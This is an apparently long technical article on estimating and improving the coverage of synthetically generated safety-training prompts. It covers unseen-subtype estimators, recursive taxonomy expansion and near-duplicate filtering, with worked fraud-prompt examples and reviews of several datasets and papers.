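A bias-corrected version, which also works when *f*₂ is zero, is *S* + *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / [2(*f*₂ + 1)]. For Shakespeare, the original formula adds about 23,800 unseen words.

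In the fraud example, a typical sample of 100 prompts would contain about 13 subtypes, with four appearing once and two appearing twice. Good-Turing gives a 4% chance that the next prompt belongs to an unseen subtype. The original Chao1 formula estimates 17 subtypes in total and the corrected one 15, although the true number is 20. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to music, explains that the formula estimates only the minimum number of unseen types.

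The low Good-Turing figure could be misleading because it estimates the combined probability of all unseen subtypes, not how many there are. Seven rare subtypes can share 4%. The effective number also leaves out unseen subtypes, because they add nothing to the entropy of a sample. *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process* (2026) uses the Good-Turing figure to help set up an entropy estimator that allows for unseen types.

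A developer may also want to know whether more calls would be worthwhile. The Good-Toulmin formula predicts how many new subtypes would appear if the number of prompts doubled:

expected new subtypes = *f*₁ − *f*₂ + *f*₃ − *f*₄ + …

For 100 fraud prompts, the formula gives an average of 3.7 − 2.1 + 1.7 − 1.2 + 0.7 − …, or about 2.5. This matches the example's probabilities, under which the expected number of missing subtypes falls from 7.0 to 4.5 after 200 prompts. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, notes that the formula becomes too erratic to predict much beyond a doubling of the sample. Smoothed versions can predict further ahead, and *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses one to estimate how much knowledge language models have but have not expressed.

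### When the prompts are not independent

These formulas normally assume that each prompt is an independent draw from the same distribution. Many pipelines break this assumption. IBM's template, for example, asks for five requests per call, and other pipelines feed the generator its earlier output.

Suppose that 20 calls each return five prompts about a single fraud subtype. Every subtype in the resulting 100 prompts appears at least five times, so *f*₁ is zero. Good-Turing then estimates a zero chance of finding a new subtype, and Chao1 estimates that none remain. But the dataset contains only 20 independent choices of subtype, which would miss about 13 of the 20 subtypes on average.

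Removing near-duplicates can cause the opposite error. In the earlier sample of 100 prompts, suppose a filter deletes one prompt from each of the two subtypes that appeared twice. Six subtypes then appear once and none appears twice, so the corrected Chao1 estimate rises from 15 to 28. Developers should therefore calculate these estimates from the unfiltered output.

Eriksson suggests treating the group as the independent unit. Butterflies caught on the same day may share a habitat, so it is more realistic to treat days as independent than individual butterflies. A developer can likewise count the calls in which each subtype appears, ignoring repeats within a call. Eriksson proves that the Good-Toulmin formula remains useful for such groups if their size is limited. Grouping doesn't solve the problem when later calls depend on earlier output.

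Chao1 estimates can be uncertain when applied to text from language models. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) collected short instructions that might improve a prompt and used Chao1 to estimate how many different ones existed. For a question-answering benchmark, the estimate from three combined runs was 337. Leaving out one run at a time gave estimates from 159 to 498, and resampling whole runs extended the plausible range down to 23. The estimate rose to 1,061 when the instructions came from a more capable model.

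The results also depended on which instructions counted as the same. Under strict matching, almost every instruction was new, and the number of distinct instructions looked unlimited. Looser matching produced finite estimates, from about 191 on one benchmark to 550 on another. Someone auditing fraud prompts must similarly decide whether phishing by email and phishing by text message are one subtype or two.

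Spangher and colleagues stress that such estimates apply only to the process that produced the sample. If the generator always refuses to write about a subtype, it has zero probability of producing that subtype, so the counts contain no evidence of it, no matter how many calls the developer makes.

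## How does recursive subtopic expansion work, and what does it miss?

When a developer asks for fraud prompts without naming a subtype, the generator writes about phishing far more often than charity fraud. Recursive subtopic expansion sets the subtopics in advance. The developer has a model split fraud into subtopics and then split those again, which produces a tree whose lowest entries, the leaves, are narrow topics such as false charity appeals after a natural disaster. The developer then asks the generator for a fixed number of prompts about each leaf, one leaf at a time.

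Expansion lets the developer set each subtype's share of the prompts, but it doesn't change how the generator writes about a subtype. For example, a developer can request 50 charity-fraud prompts in every 1,000, but those 50 may still resemble one another. The method also doesn't improve coverage of subtypes missing from the tree.

### Growing the tree

Davidson and colleagues give a detailed algorithm for Simula, which can build datasets on any subject. A model first proposes the features that should vary across the dataset. For fraud prompts, these could be the kind of fraud, the victim and the form of the request. A person or a model can reject any of them, and each remaining feature becomes the root of its own tree. The program then grows each tree one level at a time:

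1. For each entry on the current level, the program gives the model the developer's instructions, the entry's ancestors and its siblings, and asks several times for a list of children. It pools the lists.
2. In a separate call, the model criticizes the pooled list. It adds missing children, removes irrelevant ones, merges those that overlap and rewrites vague ones.
3. After each level, the model can write a plan for the next one, so that different branches divide their subjects about equally finely.
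4. The program repeats these steps until the tree reaches the depth the developer chose.

An entry's ancestors make its meaning clear to the model. "Impersonation" under charity fraud, for example, means posing as a charity, while under investment fraud it means posing as a broker. The siblings show where one entry should stop and the next begin. Showing the model that phishing has its own entry should make it less likely to list phishing emails again under charity fraud.

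Asking the model for a list several times helps find topics it mentions only occasionally. If a single list has a 30% chance of including grant fraud, the chance that at least one of five independent lists includes it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But if the chance is 2% per list, five lists raise it to only about 10%.

To generate data, Simula picks an entry from each tree and has a model turn the combination into a more specific instruction, which Davidson and colleagues call a meta-prompt and which the generator then works from. AART also combined entries, but they came from several flat lists, and the model wrote each list in a single step. Simula also restricts which trees and entries can go together, to avoid combinations that make no sense.

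### Branching, depth and prompts per leaf

Suppose every entry has *b* children and the tree has *d* levels below the harm category. The number of leaves is then *b*ᵈ, and the program has to expand

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ⁻¹ = (*b*ᵈ − 1) / (*b* − 1)

entries to reach them. If it asks for *k* lists and one critique per entry, plus a plan between levels, the tree takes

(*k* + 1) × (*b*ᵈ − 1) / (*b* − 1) + (*d* − 1)

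calls to the model. With *q* prompts per leaf, the dataset will have *q* × *b*ᵈ prompts. The next table uses five children per entry, five lists per expansion and ten prompts per leaf.

| Levels below the category | Leaves | Calls to build the tree | Prompts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 37 | 250 |
| 3 | 125 | 188 | 1,250 |
| 4 | 625 | 939 | 6,250 |

Building the tree takes few calls compared with the number it can save. In the invented fraud example, plain prompting needed 12,500 calls to produce an expected 50 prompts about charity fraud. A developer using a tree with one leaf for each of the 20 subtypes could get 50 prompts about every subtype from 1,000 calls, if the generator follows its instructions.

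Real trees branch less evenly, so an equal quota for every entry can create a new imbalance between categories. Stepanov and Smechov (2026), in *Opir*, train a family of guard models on data generated from a taxonomy with 16 top-level categories, 126 second-level entries and 854 leaves. Their pipeline generates 30 unsafe prompts for each entry at every level, or about 29,000 excluding the branch for safe content. The category for violence and physical harm has 36 entries, counting the category itself, so it receives 1,080 prompts. Biological, medical and environmental harm has 200 entries and receives 6,000.

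Dividing a category more finely therefore gives it more training data, perhaps unintentionally. Setting a quota for each category and splitting it among the leaves would prevent this, but leaves in the more finely divided category would get fewer prompts. If both categories got 1,000 prompts, each violence leaf would have about 33 and each biological leaf fewer than 6. Simula lets the developer set weights for different groups of content, but someone still has to choose the weights.

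In the Opir taxonomy, nine of the 16 top-level categories average exactly six leaves per second-level entry. Kinds of harm are unlikely to divide so evenly. A target of six would explain the pattern, but it would also encourage padding narrow areas and leaving harms out of broad ones.

### From handwritten topics to thousands of subcategories

People can also add the narrow topics themselves. In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) did this for a guard model's training data. They started with 13 subcategories in four broad groups and listed "pinpoint" topics within them. Under social stereotypes, for instance, these included body shaming and discrimination based on immigration status. In each call, they gave GPT-4 a topic, its subcategory and a description, and asked for three requests that a model should refuse.

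Rao and colleagues introduced the narrow topics to make the generated scenarios more targeted and varied. Their training set includes 16,513 direct harmful prompts from this pipeline, some of which appear twice, once with a refusal and once with a compliant answer. Subcategories range from 882 items for misinformation that causes material harm to 3,178 for social stereotypes. Fraud and other illegal activities share a subcategory of 1,164 items. These counts aren't broken down by pinpoint topic, so readers can't tell from them whether GPT-4 covered the topics evenly.

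Kumar and colleagues took the upper levels of SAGE-RT's taxonomy from ALERT, an existing safety taxonomy with 6 categories and 32 subcategories. They thought ALERT's subcategories were too broad for generating data. One was a catch-all for other sexual content, which could hide serious and distinct kinds of abuse. So they gave a Mistral model each category and subcategory and had it propose narrower topics that were not supposed to overlap.

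The number of leaves is uncertain because the main text gives 320, exactly ten per subcategory, while the abstract gives 279. The smaller number could be the count after entries were merged or deleted. The dataset's size weakly favors 279. The pipeline writes five intermediate texts per leaf in each format and extracts nine kinds of prompt from every text. With the four formats the paper names, a single pass would produce 50,220 prompts from 279 leaves or 57,600 from 320. The reported total of 51,000 is closer to the first figure, but failed generations or additional passes could also explain the difference.

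The more than 1,500 topics also mentioned in the abstract come from later steps in the pipeline and are not leaves of the tree. The expansion did not change ALERT's upper levels, so any subcategory missing from ALERT would be missing from SAGE-RT unless it happened to come up under another heading.

*HaloGuard 1.0* has a much larger tree. Its written policy divides 46 policy areas into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories, and the developers fixed this structure before generating any prompts. The 29 areas that concern harmful subjects contain 380 of the categories and 2,416 of the subcategories. These areas cover fewer than 2,416 harms because they also contain entries for legitimate requests on the same subjects, such as figurative uses of violent language.

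The claim in *HaloGuard 1.0* that coarse instructions cause collapse is plausible, but the paper's evaluation does not test it. The evaluation compares the finished guard models with others that differ in size, training data and languages, so the results can't show what the subcategories contributed. A direct test would use the same generator to write equal numbers of prompts from the 29 area names and from the subcategories, then count how many subtypes from another source's taxonomy appear in each set.

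### How much of an expert taxonomy can a model reproduce?

Davidson and colleagues tested tree building separately from data generation. They chose six existing expert taxonomies and had Gemini 2.5 Flash build two trees for each subject, one with Simula's full method and one with a plain one-step expansion. A model then compared the trees with the expert versions.

The comparison used two main measures:

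completeness = expert concepts that also appear in the generated tree / all sound concepts in the expert taxonomy

soundness = relevant, non-redundant entries in the generated tree / all its entries

Three of the taxonomies cover factual subjects, such as the chemical elements. The other three are conceptual, meaning experts could reasonably divide the subject in different ways. Harm categories are also conceptual.

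| Expert taxonomy | Type | Completeness, full method | Completeness, one step | Soundness, full method | Soundness, one step |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful online content | Conceptual | 0.749 | 0.588 | 0.980 | 0.957 |
| Risks of language models | Conceptual | 0.867 | 0.467 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Logical fallacies | Conceptual | 0.726 | 0.458 | 0.919 | 0.966 |
| Chemical elements | Factual | 0.993 | 0.775 | 0.987 | 0.864 |
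| Minerals | Factual | 0.762 | 0.442 | 0.340 | 0.329 |
| Animal classes | Factual | 0.458 | 0.349 | 0.926 | 0.918 |

On the conceptual taxonomies, average completeness was 0.78 with the full method and 0.50 with one step. On the factual taxonomies, it was 0.74 and 0.52. Of the three conceptual taxonomies, harmful online content improved the least.

One-step expansion can miss topics that the model knows. It left out more than a fifth of the chemical elements, but the full method recovered 99% of them, so the model evidently knew nearly all. The model may not know many of the animal classes, since even repeated proposals and criticism recovered fewer than half. In the mineral trees, about two-thirds of the entries were irrelevant, misplaced or redundant, so a developer who requested prompts from every leaf of such a tree would waste most of the prompts.

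Davidson and colleagues also measured novelty, the number of sound new concepts in the generated tree divided by the number of concepts in the expert taxonomy. For harmful content it was 0.865. So for every 100 concepts in the expert taxonomy, the generated tree had about 75 of the same concepts and 87 new ones, and merging the two would give about 187. Some of the new concepts may be finer divisions of ones the experts had already included.

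The full method differed from the one-step version in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether the repeated proposals, the criticism or the planning helped most. The full method also produced much larger trees on the conceptual subjects, with 1.72 sound entries for each entry in the expert taxonomy, compared with 0.83 for one-step expansion. A larger tree has more chances to match the taxonomy, so a one-step request for twice as many entries would have been a stricter baseline.

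The second weakness is that the judge came from the same model family as the tree builder. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that models can prefer model-written text, though they asked the judge only whether entries were equivalent or appropriate, not which tree was better. If the judge accepted loose matches as equivalent, the completeness scores are too high.

### The separate effects of depth and varied instructions

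A more complete tree is useful only if it makes the data more varied. To test this, Davidson and colleagues generated data with several versions of Simula. The baseline used only the top level of each tree and wrote items directly from the chosen entries. A second version drew from all levels but still wrote items directly. A third used only the top level but turned the entries into meta-prompts and made half of these more complex. The last two versions combined both changes, and one of them also had a model criticize the output.

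Drawing from all levels increased the distance between items across the dataset, and the meta-prompts increased the distance between close neighbors. Using both generally increased variety more than using either alone. The criticism step had little effect.

This pattern fits the distinction between varying the subtype and varying the wording. A deeper tree spreads the items over more topics, while varied instructions make items on the same topic less alike. A deep fraud tree with one fixed template would therefore probably produce repetitive items within each leaf, and a shallow tree with varied instructions would probably miss some types of fraud.

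However, the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the meta-prompts, because that version also made half of the instructions more complex. None of its datasets consisted of unsafe prompts, and a generator that has learned to avoid certain harms might respond differently to a deeper tree.

In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated test questions on medical advice and self-harm using either two or three levels of a taxonomy. With the third level, the average rate of unsafe answers across four tested models rose from 24.9% to 29.8% on medical advice and from 13.8% to 16.5% on self-harm. Both increases were statistically significant. But a failure rate doesn't measure variety, since harder questions can raise it even if they all concern the same few subtypes.

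### Omitted branches and shared blind spots

An omission near the top of the tree removes the most topics. In a tree with three levels and five children per entry, a missing leaf removes 1 of 125 topics, a missing second-level entry removes 5, and a missing top-level entry removes 25.

Small omissions also accumulate with depth. If every expansion produces 90% of the children it should, a tree with three levels will contain about 0.9³, or 73%, of the leaves, and one with five levels about 59%. The deeper tree covers a smaller share of what a complete tree of the same depth would contain, even though it looks more thorough because it has more entries. Davidson and colleagues recognize this risk and use repeated proposals and a critic to reduce it.

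When the same model builds the tree and writes the prompts, topics that it neglects as a generator could be missing from its tree too. Listing topics should reduce this risk compared with sampling prompts, because a topic like phishing takes up only one place in a list, however likely the model is to generate it. The model also sees the topics it has already listed, so it is less likely to repeat them. But a list can still be narrow, as AART's unedited list of dangerous activities was.

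Asking a model repeatedly to propose topics and criticize its own proposals can recover topics that it knows but tends to skip. This is less likely to recover topics that the model doesn't associate with the category or refuses to name. A different model can help with those. In the study by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.5 proposed the topics that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had missed. Building the tree from several models' proposals would therefore probably fill more gaps than asking one model more often, though models trained on similar text may miss some of the same topics.

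### Expert review and outside sources

Human experts can look for missing branches, but their time is limited, so it makes sense to start with the upper levels of the tree. In the tree with 125 leaves, the upper two levels have only 30 entries in total. An expert can read all of them, and filling each gap found there adds between 5 and 25 leaves.

Rashid and colleagues' experience supports this division of work. A language model drafted the first two levels of their taxonomies and experts refined them. Eleven researchers then reviewed the results, three to a sample, and agreed in at least 90% of cases. They disagreed substantially on the third level, which made it impractical to have people annotate that level for every new subject.

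They responded by fine-tuning a model to write the third level. They used 2,576 expert-written examples in five languages, 80% for training and the rest for validation and testing. They compared the model's topics with the experts' using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of topics two lists share divided by the number of distinct topics across the two lists. For example, two lists of three topics each, with two in common, score 2/4, or 0.5. The average score rose from 0.54 before fine-tuning to 0.70 afterward.

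Four experts also rated taxonomies from both models without knowing which model had written them. They judged 88% of the fine-tuned model's entries accurate, compared with 60% for the original model. However, these taxonomies covered education and culture rather than harm categories. The training examples included 327 on health or medical advice but only 19 on harassment and 21 on sexual content.

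Experts disagree at this level, so agreement with their answers is also a doubtful standard for it. The fine-tuned model may have learned one group's way of dividing a subject, including what that group left out. Rashid and colleagues themselves recommend a more diverse group of data creators, ideally with several for each country or language.

Their template for the third level also leaves gaps because it asks for the three keywords *most related* to a topic. If investment fraud has ten distinct forms, a list of three must leave out at least seven, and the wording favors the most typical ones. Simula, by contrast, includes an instruction to look for missing subtopics. A developer can improve the template by letting the number of subtopics vary and asking for uncommon cases.

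Outside sources can also help find what a model leaves out. Rashid and colleagues had a model with web search look for published research on each topic and extract the occupations, countries and social groups it described. This ties the prompts to documented situations, although Rashid and colleagues warn that the search step can still invent information. But the search starts from topics already in the tree, so it mainly adds people and places to existing branches. To find a missing kind of fraud, a developer would have to start from an outside source, for example by checking whether each offense in an official fraud classification appears in the tree. Simula can also take a sample of existing data as input, which could add topics from real cases.

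### Overlapping leaves

Entries in different branches can describe the same harm. A fraud tree might have "messages that imitate a charity" under phishing and "false online appeals" under charity fraud. Simula's builder is given an entry's ancestors and siblings when it proposes children, but not the children of other branches. The critic can merge duplicates within one list but may miss those elsewhere in the tree.

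When leaves overlap, the leaf count overstates the number of distinct subtypes, and the repeated subtype gets several quotas. Suppose a tree has 20 leaves with equal quotas, but four of them describe phishing. The dataset then has 17 subtypes, and phishing accounts for 20% of the prompts. The effective number of subtypes is about 15 by the Shannon formula. A coverage count of the tree's leaves would still show 20 out of 20 filled.

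To catch this, a developer can compare the embeddings of all the leaf descriptions after each level and have a person or a model review the closest pairs. Overlap can also be caught when Simula writes its plan between levels, because the model is given all the new entries at that point. Some overlap is harmless, and merging too many entries can remove a rare subtype that sounds like a common one. The decision to merge should depend on whether the entries describe different harms, not on shared wording.

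### Thin leaves and collapse within a leaf

Expanding the tree further eventually stops producing new kinds of harm. New leaves may then divide phishing by phone brand or day of the week, which adds scenarios but no subtypes. If the quota stays at 50 prompts per leaf, the generator has to rephrase the same idea, add contrived details or move to a neighboring topic.

This drift can bring back the original imbalance. Suppose the tree has 20 correct leaves with equal quotas, and one of them is phishing. If one in five prompts from each of the other leaves is also about phishing, its share rises from 5% to 24%. The developer's records would still show an even spread, because they store each prompt under the leaf it was generated for. Simula has a model check whether each item meets its requirements and revises or rejects those that fail. A developer should also label a sample of the finished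 prompts without looking at which leaf each came from.

*HaloGuard 1.0* acknowledges that a fine taxonomy can leave some entries with too few examples, create inconsistent boundaries and introduce labeling errors. Its developers set a target number of prompts for every subcategory and repeat examples from those that fall short, which gives these subcategories more weight in training but adds no variety. They also combine subcategories with settings for interaction type, level of detail and format. Three settings for each would give 27 versions of a subcategory, which can differ in form but may all describe the same scenario.

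Mode collapse can recur even in a well-chosen leaf, because the developer again calls the generator repeatedly with the same instructions. Davidson and colleagues describe the problem using the number of items requested, *N*, and the number of distinct combinations of entries, *V*. If a developer combines 20 kinds of fraud with 10 kinds of victim, *V* is 200. A dataset of 100 prompts can then include at most half the combinations, while a dataset of 800 can include each one four times. As *N*/*V* grows, independent calls for the same combination tend to produce increasingly similar meta-prompts.

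The first remedy is to have the model write several meta-prompts in one reply and pick one at random. If a single request about charity fraud leads to a disaster appeal 70% of the time, 35 of 50 prompts would be disaster appeals. If the model instead lists five different scenarios and the program picks one, that number should fall to about 10. But the calls are still independent, so the model may list the same five scenarios every time.

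For very large values of *N*/*V*, Simula can instead write the meta-prompts one after another, with the earlier attempts included in the model's input. This gives the model the information it needs to avoid repeating itself, but the input grows with every attempt, and the calls for a leaf can no longer run in parallel. Including earlier attempts also doesn't guarantee new ideas. The generators that Ma and colleagues studied had a log of previous rounds and still reached a plateau.

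## How are near-duplicates rejected, and is rejection enough?

A generator can repeat itself even when it is shown its earlier prompts, so many pipelines also check the output. A program compares each new prompt with those already kept and discards it if it is too similar to any of them. This removes repetition fairly reliably, but a filter can only delete prompts. If the generator rarely writes about charity fraud, the filtered dataset will still have few examples of it.

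### From exact copies to paraphrases

The simplest filter removes exact copies. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, standardizes each text and computes a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts. This is fast, but it misses even slight rewordings because changing a single word changes the code.

ROUGE-L allows for small changes. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, a common version of the score is

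ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), an early pipeline for synthetic instructions, started with 175 handwritten tasks and used GPT-3 to write new ones. A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L score with every existing instruction was below 0.7. The final dataset has 52,445 instructions.

Filtering by ROUGE-L can reject prompts on different topics and accept prompts that mean nearly the same thing. "Explain how investigators detect fraud in insurance claims" and "Explain how investigators detect fraud in charity appeals" share six of their eight words, so they score 0.75. The Self-Instruct filter would reject the second, although it concerns a different subtype of fraud. "What signs reveal a false insurance claim?" is close in meaning to the first prompt but shares only the word "insurance," so it scores 0.13 and passes.

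MinHash makes word overlap practical to check in large datasets. It breaks each text into short overlapping sequences of words or characters, then estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts' sequences, the measure of overlap that Rashid and colleagues used for lists of topics. To do this, it applies many hash functions to each text's sequences and stores the smallest value from each function. For each function, the probability that two texts have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity, because every sequence in the combined set is equally likely to produce that value, and the texts match only if both contain that sequence.

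The program also avoids comparing most pairs. It divides the stored values into *b* bands of *r* values and compares two texts only if they match on every value in at least one band. For texts with Jaccard similarity *J*, the probability of a comparison is

1 − (1 − *J*^*r*)^*b*

With 16 bands of 8 values, the program would compare 99% of pairs with a similarity of 0.85 but only 6% of pairs with a similarity of 0.5. *CuratorKIT* uses sequences of three characters and a default threshold of 0.85.

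MinHash measures similarity in wording, not meaning. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset of prompts for image generators, avoided it because generated prompts often follow similar sentence patterns but differ in one critical detail. *Fine-T2I* instead filtered by embedding similarity and kept about 5.6 million prompts.

Embeddings can also reveal paraphrases with almost no words in common, such as Lingo and Chhajer's example of "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel." However, prompts about different kinds of fraud can also have similar embeddings.

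### Which of two similar prompts to keep

Most of these filters work greedily, which means they decide on each prompt as it arrives and never reconsider:

```
kept = empty list
for each candidate prompt:
    s = highest similarity between the candidate and any prompt in kept
        (0 if kept is empty)
    if s < threshold:
        add the candidate to kept
    otherwise:
        discard the candidate
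```

The result depends on the order of the prompts. Suppose the similarity is 0.90 between prompts A and B, 0.90 between B and C, and 0.70 between A and C. With a threshold of 0.85, the order A, B, C leaves A and C in the dataset. If B comes first, only B remains.

Rejecting near-duplicates can disadvantage rare subtypes, because prompts about common ones usually arrive first. If a charity-fraud prompt resembles an earlier phishing prompt, the program discards the charity-fraud prompt. A developer with reliable subtype labels could process the rare subtypes first.

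*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a safety dataset with images, uses a method that doesn't depend on order. It links all pairs of images above a similarity threshold and keeps the best-quality image from each connected group. In the example above, A, B and C form one group, so the method keeps one prompt. But a long chain of similar prompts could connect phishing to charity fraud, and the method would then keep only one prompt from the whole chain.

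Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) consider balance when choosing between similar items for *UniSAFE*, a safety benchmark for models that work with both text and images. They first collected short phrases, called triggers, that name what makes a request unsafe. Some came from company policies and incident reports, and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed others. If two triggers had a cosine similarity above 0.80, a program discarded the less descriptive one. Experts then removed remaining overlaps and chose 20 triggers for each subcategory.

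Gemini wrote three descriptions of unsafe outputs for each trigger, and a second filter compared these descriptions, again with a threshold of 0.80. When a new description was too similar to an existing one, the program replaced the existing one if that would make the number of descriptions per trigger more even.

Suppose a pool has six descriptions about phishing and one about charity fraud, and a new charity-fraud description closely resembles one of the phishing descriptions. Greedy rejection would leave the counts at six and one. UniSAFE's rule could replace the phishing description with the new one, making the counts five and two. The rule needs a correct trigger label for every item, and it can protect a rare trigger only when the generator has written something about it. Lee and colleagues describe the rule but don't compare it with plain rejection.

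UniSAFE also replaces a trigger with the next one on its ranked list if an image model refuses to produce the input images for every scenario based on that trigger. This keeps the number of triggers at 20 but loses the subject that the image model refused to depict.

#### The cost of comparing every pair

A greedy filter may have to compare each candidate with every kept prompt. For a million prompts, that means up to about 500 billion comparisons. Lingo and Chhajer found a simple scan fast enough for 1,000 ideas. For more than 100,000, they recommend an approximate nearest-neighbor index, which finds likely matches without checking every stored embedding.

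*Fine-T2I* reduced the number of comparisons by dividing its prompts into 128 groups and removing near-duplicates first within each group, then across groups. If the groups are equally large, the first pass needs less than 1% of the comparisons of a full check, and the second pass has fewer prompts to compare.

### Why a threshold for one dataset may not suit another

Many pipelines use thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, but they apply them to different measures and different comparisons. Two recent safety datasets compare prompts only within narrow groups.

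Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, built a benchmark in which each task appears in harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions. They compared prompts only within the same harm domain and type of help requested, such as an explanation or a plan. They used the ROUGE-L threshold of 0.7 from Self-Instruct.

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) introduces FakeHarm, a set of 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Developers can use such prompts to train a model not to refuse a request just because it contains one alarming word. A grid divides the set into cells, many of which combine a sensitive term with a safe context. A filter rejects a prompt if its similarity to another in the same cell reaches 0.85, but the paper doesn't name the similarity measure. Because the filter doesn't compare prompts across cells, it can't reject a prompt for resembling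 one in a different context, but the same prompt could also survive in two cells.

| Source | Texts compared | Similarity measure | Threshold | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Wang and colleagues | General instructions | ROUGE-L | 0.70 | Whole pool |
| Uppaal and colleagues | Prompts with different intents | ROUGE-L | 0.70 | Same harm domain and kind of help |
| *CuratorKIT* | Training examples | MinHash on characters | 0.85 | Whole dataset |
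| *Fine-T2I* | Image prompts | MiniLM embeddings | 0.80 | Whole dataset |
| Lee and colleagues | Triggers and descriptions | MiniLM embeddings | 0.80 | Rest of the pool |
| López-Ávila and colleagues | FakeHarm prompts | Not named | 0.85 | Same cell |
| Lingo and Chhajer | Short ideas | OpenAI embeddings | 0.85 | All earlier ideas |

Two embedding models can give very different results at the same threshold because they differ in how far apart they place the same texts. Lingo and Chhajer took 1,000 packaging ideas from plain prompting and checked how many of the last 250 had a near-duplicate among the first 250. At a threshold of 0.85, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small flagged 10 ideas (4.0%), while MiniLM flagged 2 (0.8%). A developer who switched to MiniLM and kept the threshold would miss most of this repetition.

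The right similarity threshold also depends on the subject. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for training texts that resembled test questions. Texts about computer security were similar to one another by default, partly because they shared terminology, so the developers raised the threshold to 0.8. They also had a language model judge whether some of the matches were real.

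A developer can choose a threshold by measuring pairs whose relationship is already known. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) did this for medical images, using two measures:

precision = flagged pairs that show the same lesion / all flagged pairs

recall = same-lesion pairs that the filter flags / all known same-lesion pairs

Of 117,751 image pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, only 776 showed the same lesion, a precision of 0.66%. A threshold that looks strict can therefore flag almost only false matches.

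The same procedure would work within a harm category, although the precision for prompts would differ. People could label pairs of fraud prompts at several levels of similarity, marking whether both prompts in a pair describe the same subtype and scenario. The developer could then calculate precision, recall and the number of prompts lost at each threshold.

In some tasks, matches and non-matches have clearly different similarity scores. *HaloGuard 1.0* looks for refusals among machine-translated prompts by comparing each translation with 16 standard refusal phrases. It reports similarities of 0.85 to 0.95 for refusals and 0.40 to 0.61 for genuine prompts, and sets the threshold at 0.72. Similarity scores are unlikely to distinguish prompts about different kinds of fraud as clearly.

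### What a filter can and can't rebalance

Rejection can make a dataset more even if the generator repeats itself mainly on common subtypes. In the invented fraud example, suppose at most 50 prompts per subtype differ enough to pass the threshold. From 1,000 prompts, the filter would keep 50 each about phishing, invoice fraud and romance scams, and all 250 about other subtypes. Phishing's share would fall from 30% to 12.5%, and the effective number of subtypes by the Shannon formula would rise from 7.3 to about 13.5.

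However, the dataset would still have only about four prompts on charity fraud, and getting more would take as many calls as before. Rejection also helps less if the generator varies its scenarios. If the 300 phishing prompts describe different situations, the filter may keep them all and leave the imbalance unchanged.

Retrying after a rejection doesn't necessarily produce an acceptable prompt. López-Ávila and colleagues compared each new harmful political prompt with earlier ones on the same narrow point. Their program abandoned a planned prompt after three failed attempts to generate an acceptable replacement. Such a rule leaves gaps where the generator has the most trouble producing something new.

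### Lingo and Chhajer's experiment

Lingo and Chhajer tested whether a system works better when it steers the generator toward neglected ideas as well as rejecting repeated ones. Their system has three parts:

- **An obviousness filter.** The generator estimates the probability that another model would produce the same idea, and the program discards ideas with an estimate of 0.10 or more.
- **Rejection.** The program stores the embedding of every accepted idea and rejects any new idea whose similarity to a stored one exceeds 0.85.
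- **Steering.** Before each batch, the program rewrites the prompt. It lists the 10 latest ideas, five from overrepresented areas and the number of ideas in each category. It also rotates among four instructions: fill underrepresented categories, reverse a common assumption, borrow from another industry or work under an extreme constraint.

The main experiments used GPT-5-mini and 200 batches of five ideas, or 1,000 candidates per run. The topics were sustainable packaging, creative writing prompts, and exam questions in introductory biology and computer science. To measure late repetition, Lingo and Chhajer calculated the share of ideas in the last 50 batches that had a similarity above 0.85 to an idea from the first 50 batches.

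With plain prompting, late repetition was 4% for packaging, 8.4% for creative writing and 34% for exam questions. With the full system, it was zero in all three. They then tested different combinations of the parts on packaging:

| Method | Late repetition | Clusters after 200 batches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain prompting | 5.6% | 2 |
| Obviousness filter | 3.2% | 14 |
| Rejection | 0% | 9 |
| Obviousness filter and rejection | 0% | 2 |
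| Steering | 2.8% | 17 |
| Steering and rejection | 0% | 19 |
| All three | 0% | 18 |

The repetition rates are averages of two or three runs for plain prompting, the obviousness filter alone, and the two combinations that include both this filter and rejection. The other repetition rates and all the cluster counts come from one run each.

#### How much the zeros show

The repetition scores of zero are partly a result of the method. The filter rejects any idea whose similarity to an earlier one is above 0.85, and the repetition measure counts ideas above the same threshold using the same embedding model. A working filter would therefore produce a score of zero even if the remaining ideas covered no more ground.

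Two further checks give the result some independent support. Late repetition in the full system's output was also zero when measured with MiniLM at thresholds of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. When Lingo and Chhajer loosened the rejection threshold to 0.90, late repetition stayed at zero, but it rose to 2.5% at 0.95, where the system accepted 999 of 1,000 ideas.

#### Whether steering adds variety

The full system produced 18 clusters and rejection alone produced 9, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that steering doubles the range of ideas. Rejection alone doesn't change the prompt, so it can only delete ideas that plain prompting produces. Lingo and Chhajer found that the rejection rule would have removed only 30 of 1,000 such ideas. Deleting 3% of the ideas is unlikely to explain a rise from 2 clusters to 9. Cluster counts for plain prompting also vary widely between runs and with the minimum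 cluster size, as described earlier.

The results with steering were more consistent. All three methods that included it produced 17 to 19 clusters, and the full system's count barely changed between runs. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the generator, adding steering to the obviousness filter and rejection also reduced the share of candidates discarded as near-duplicates from 30.1% to 11.0%.

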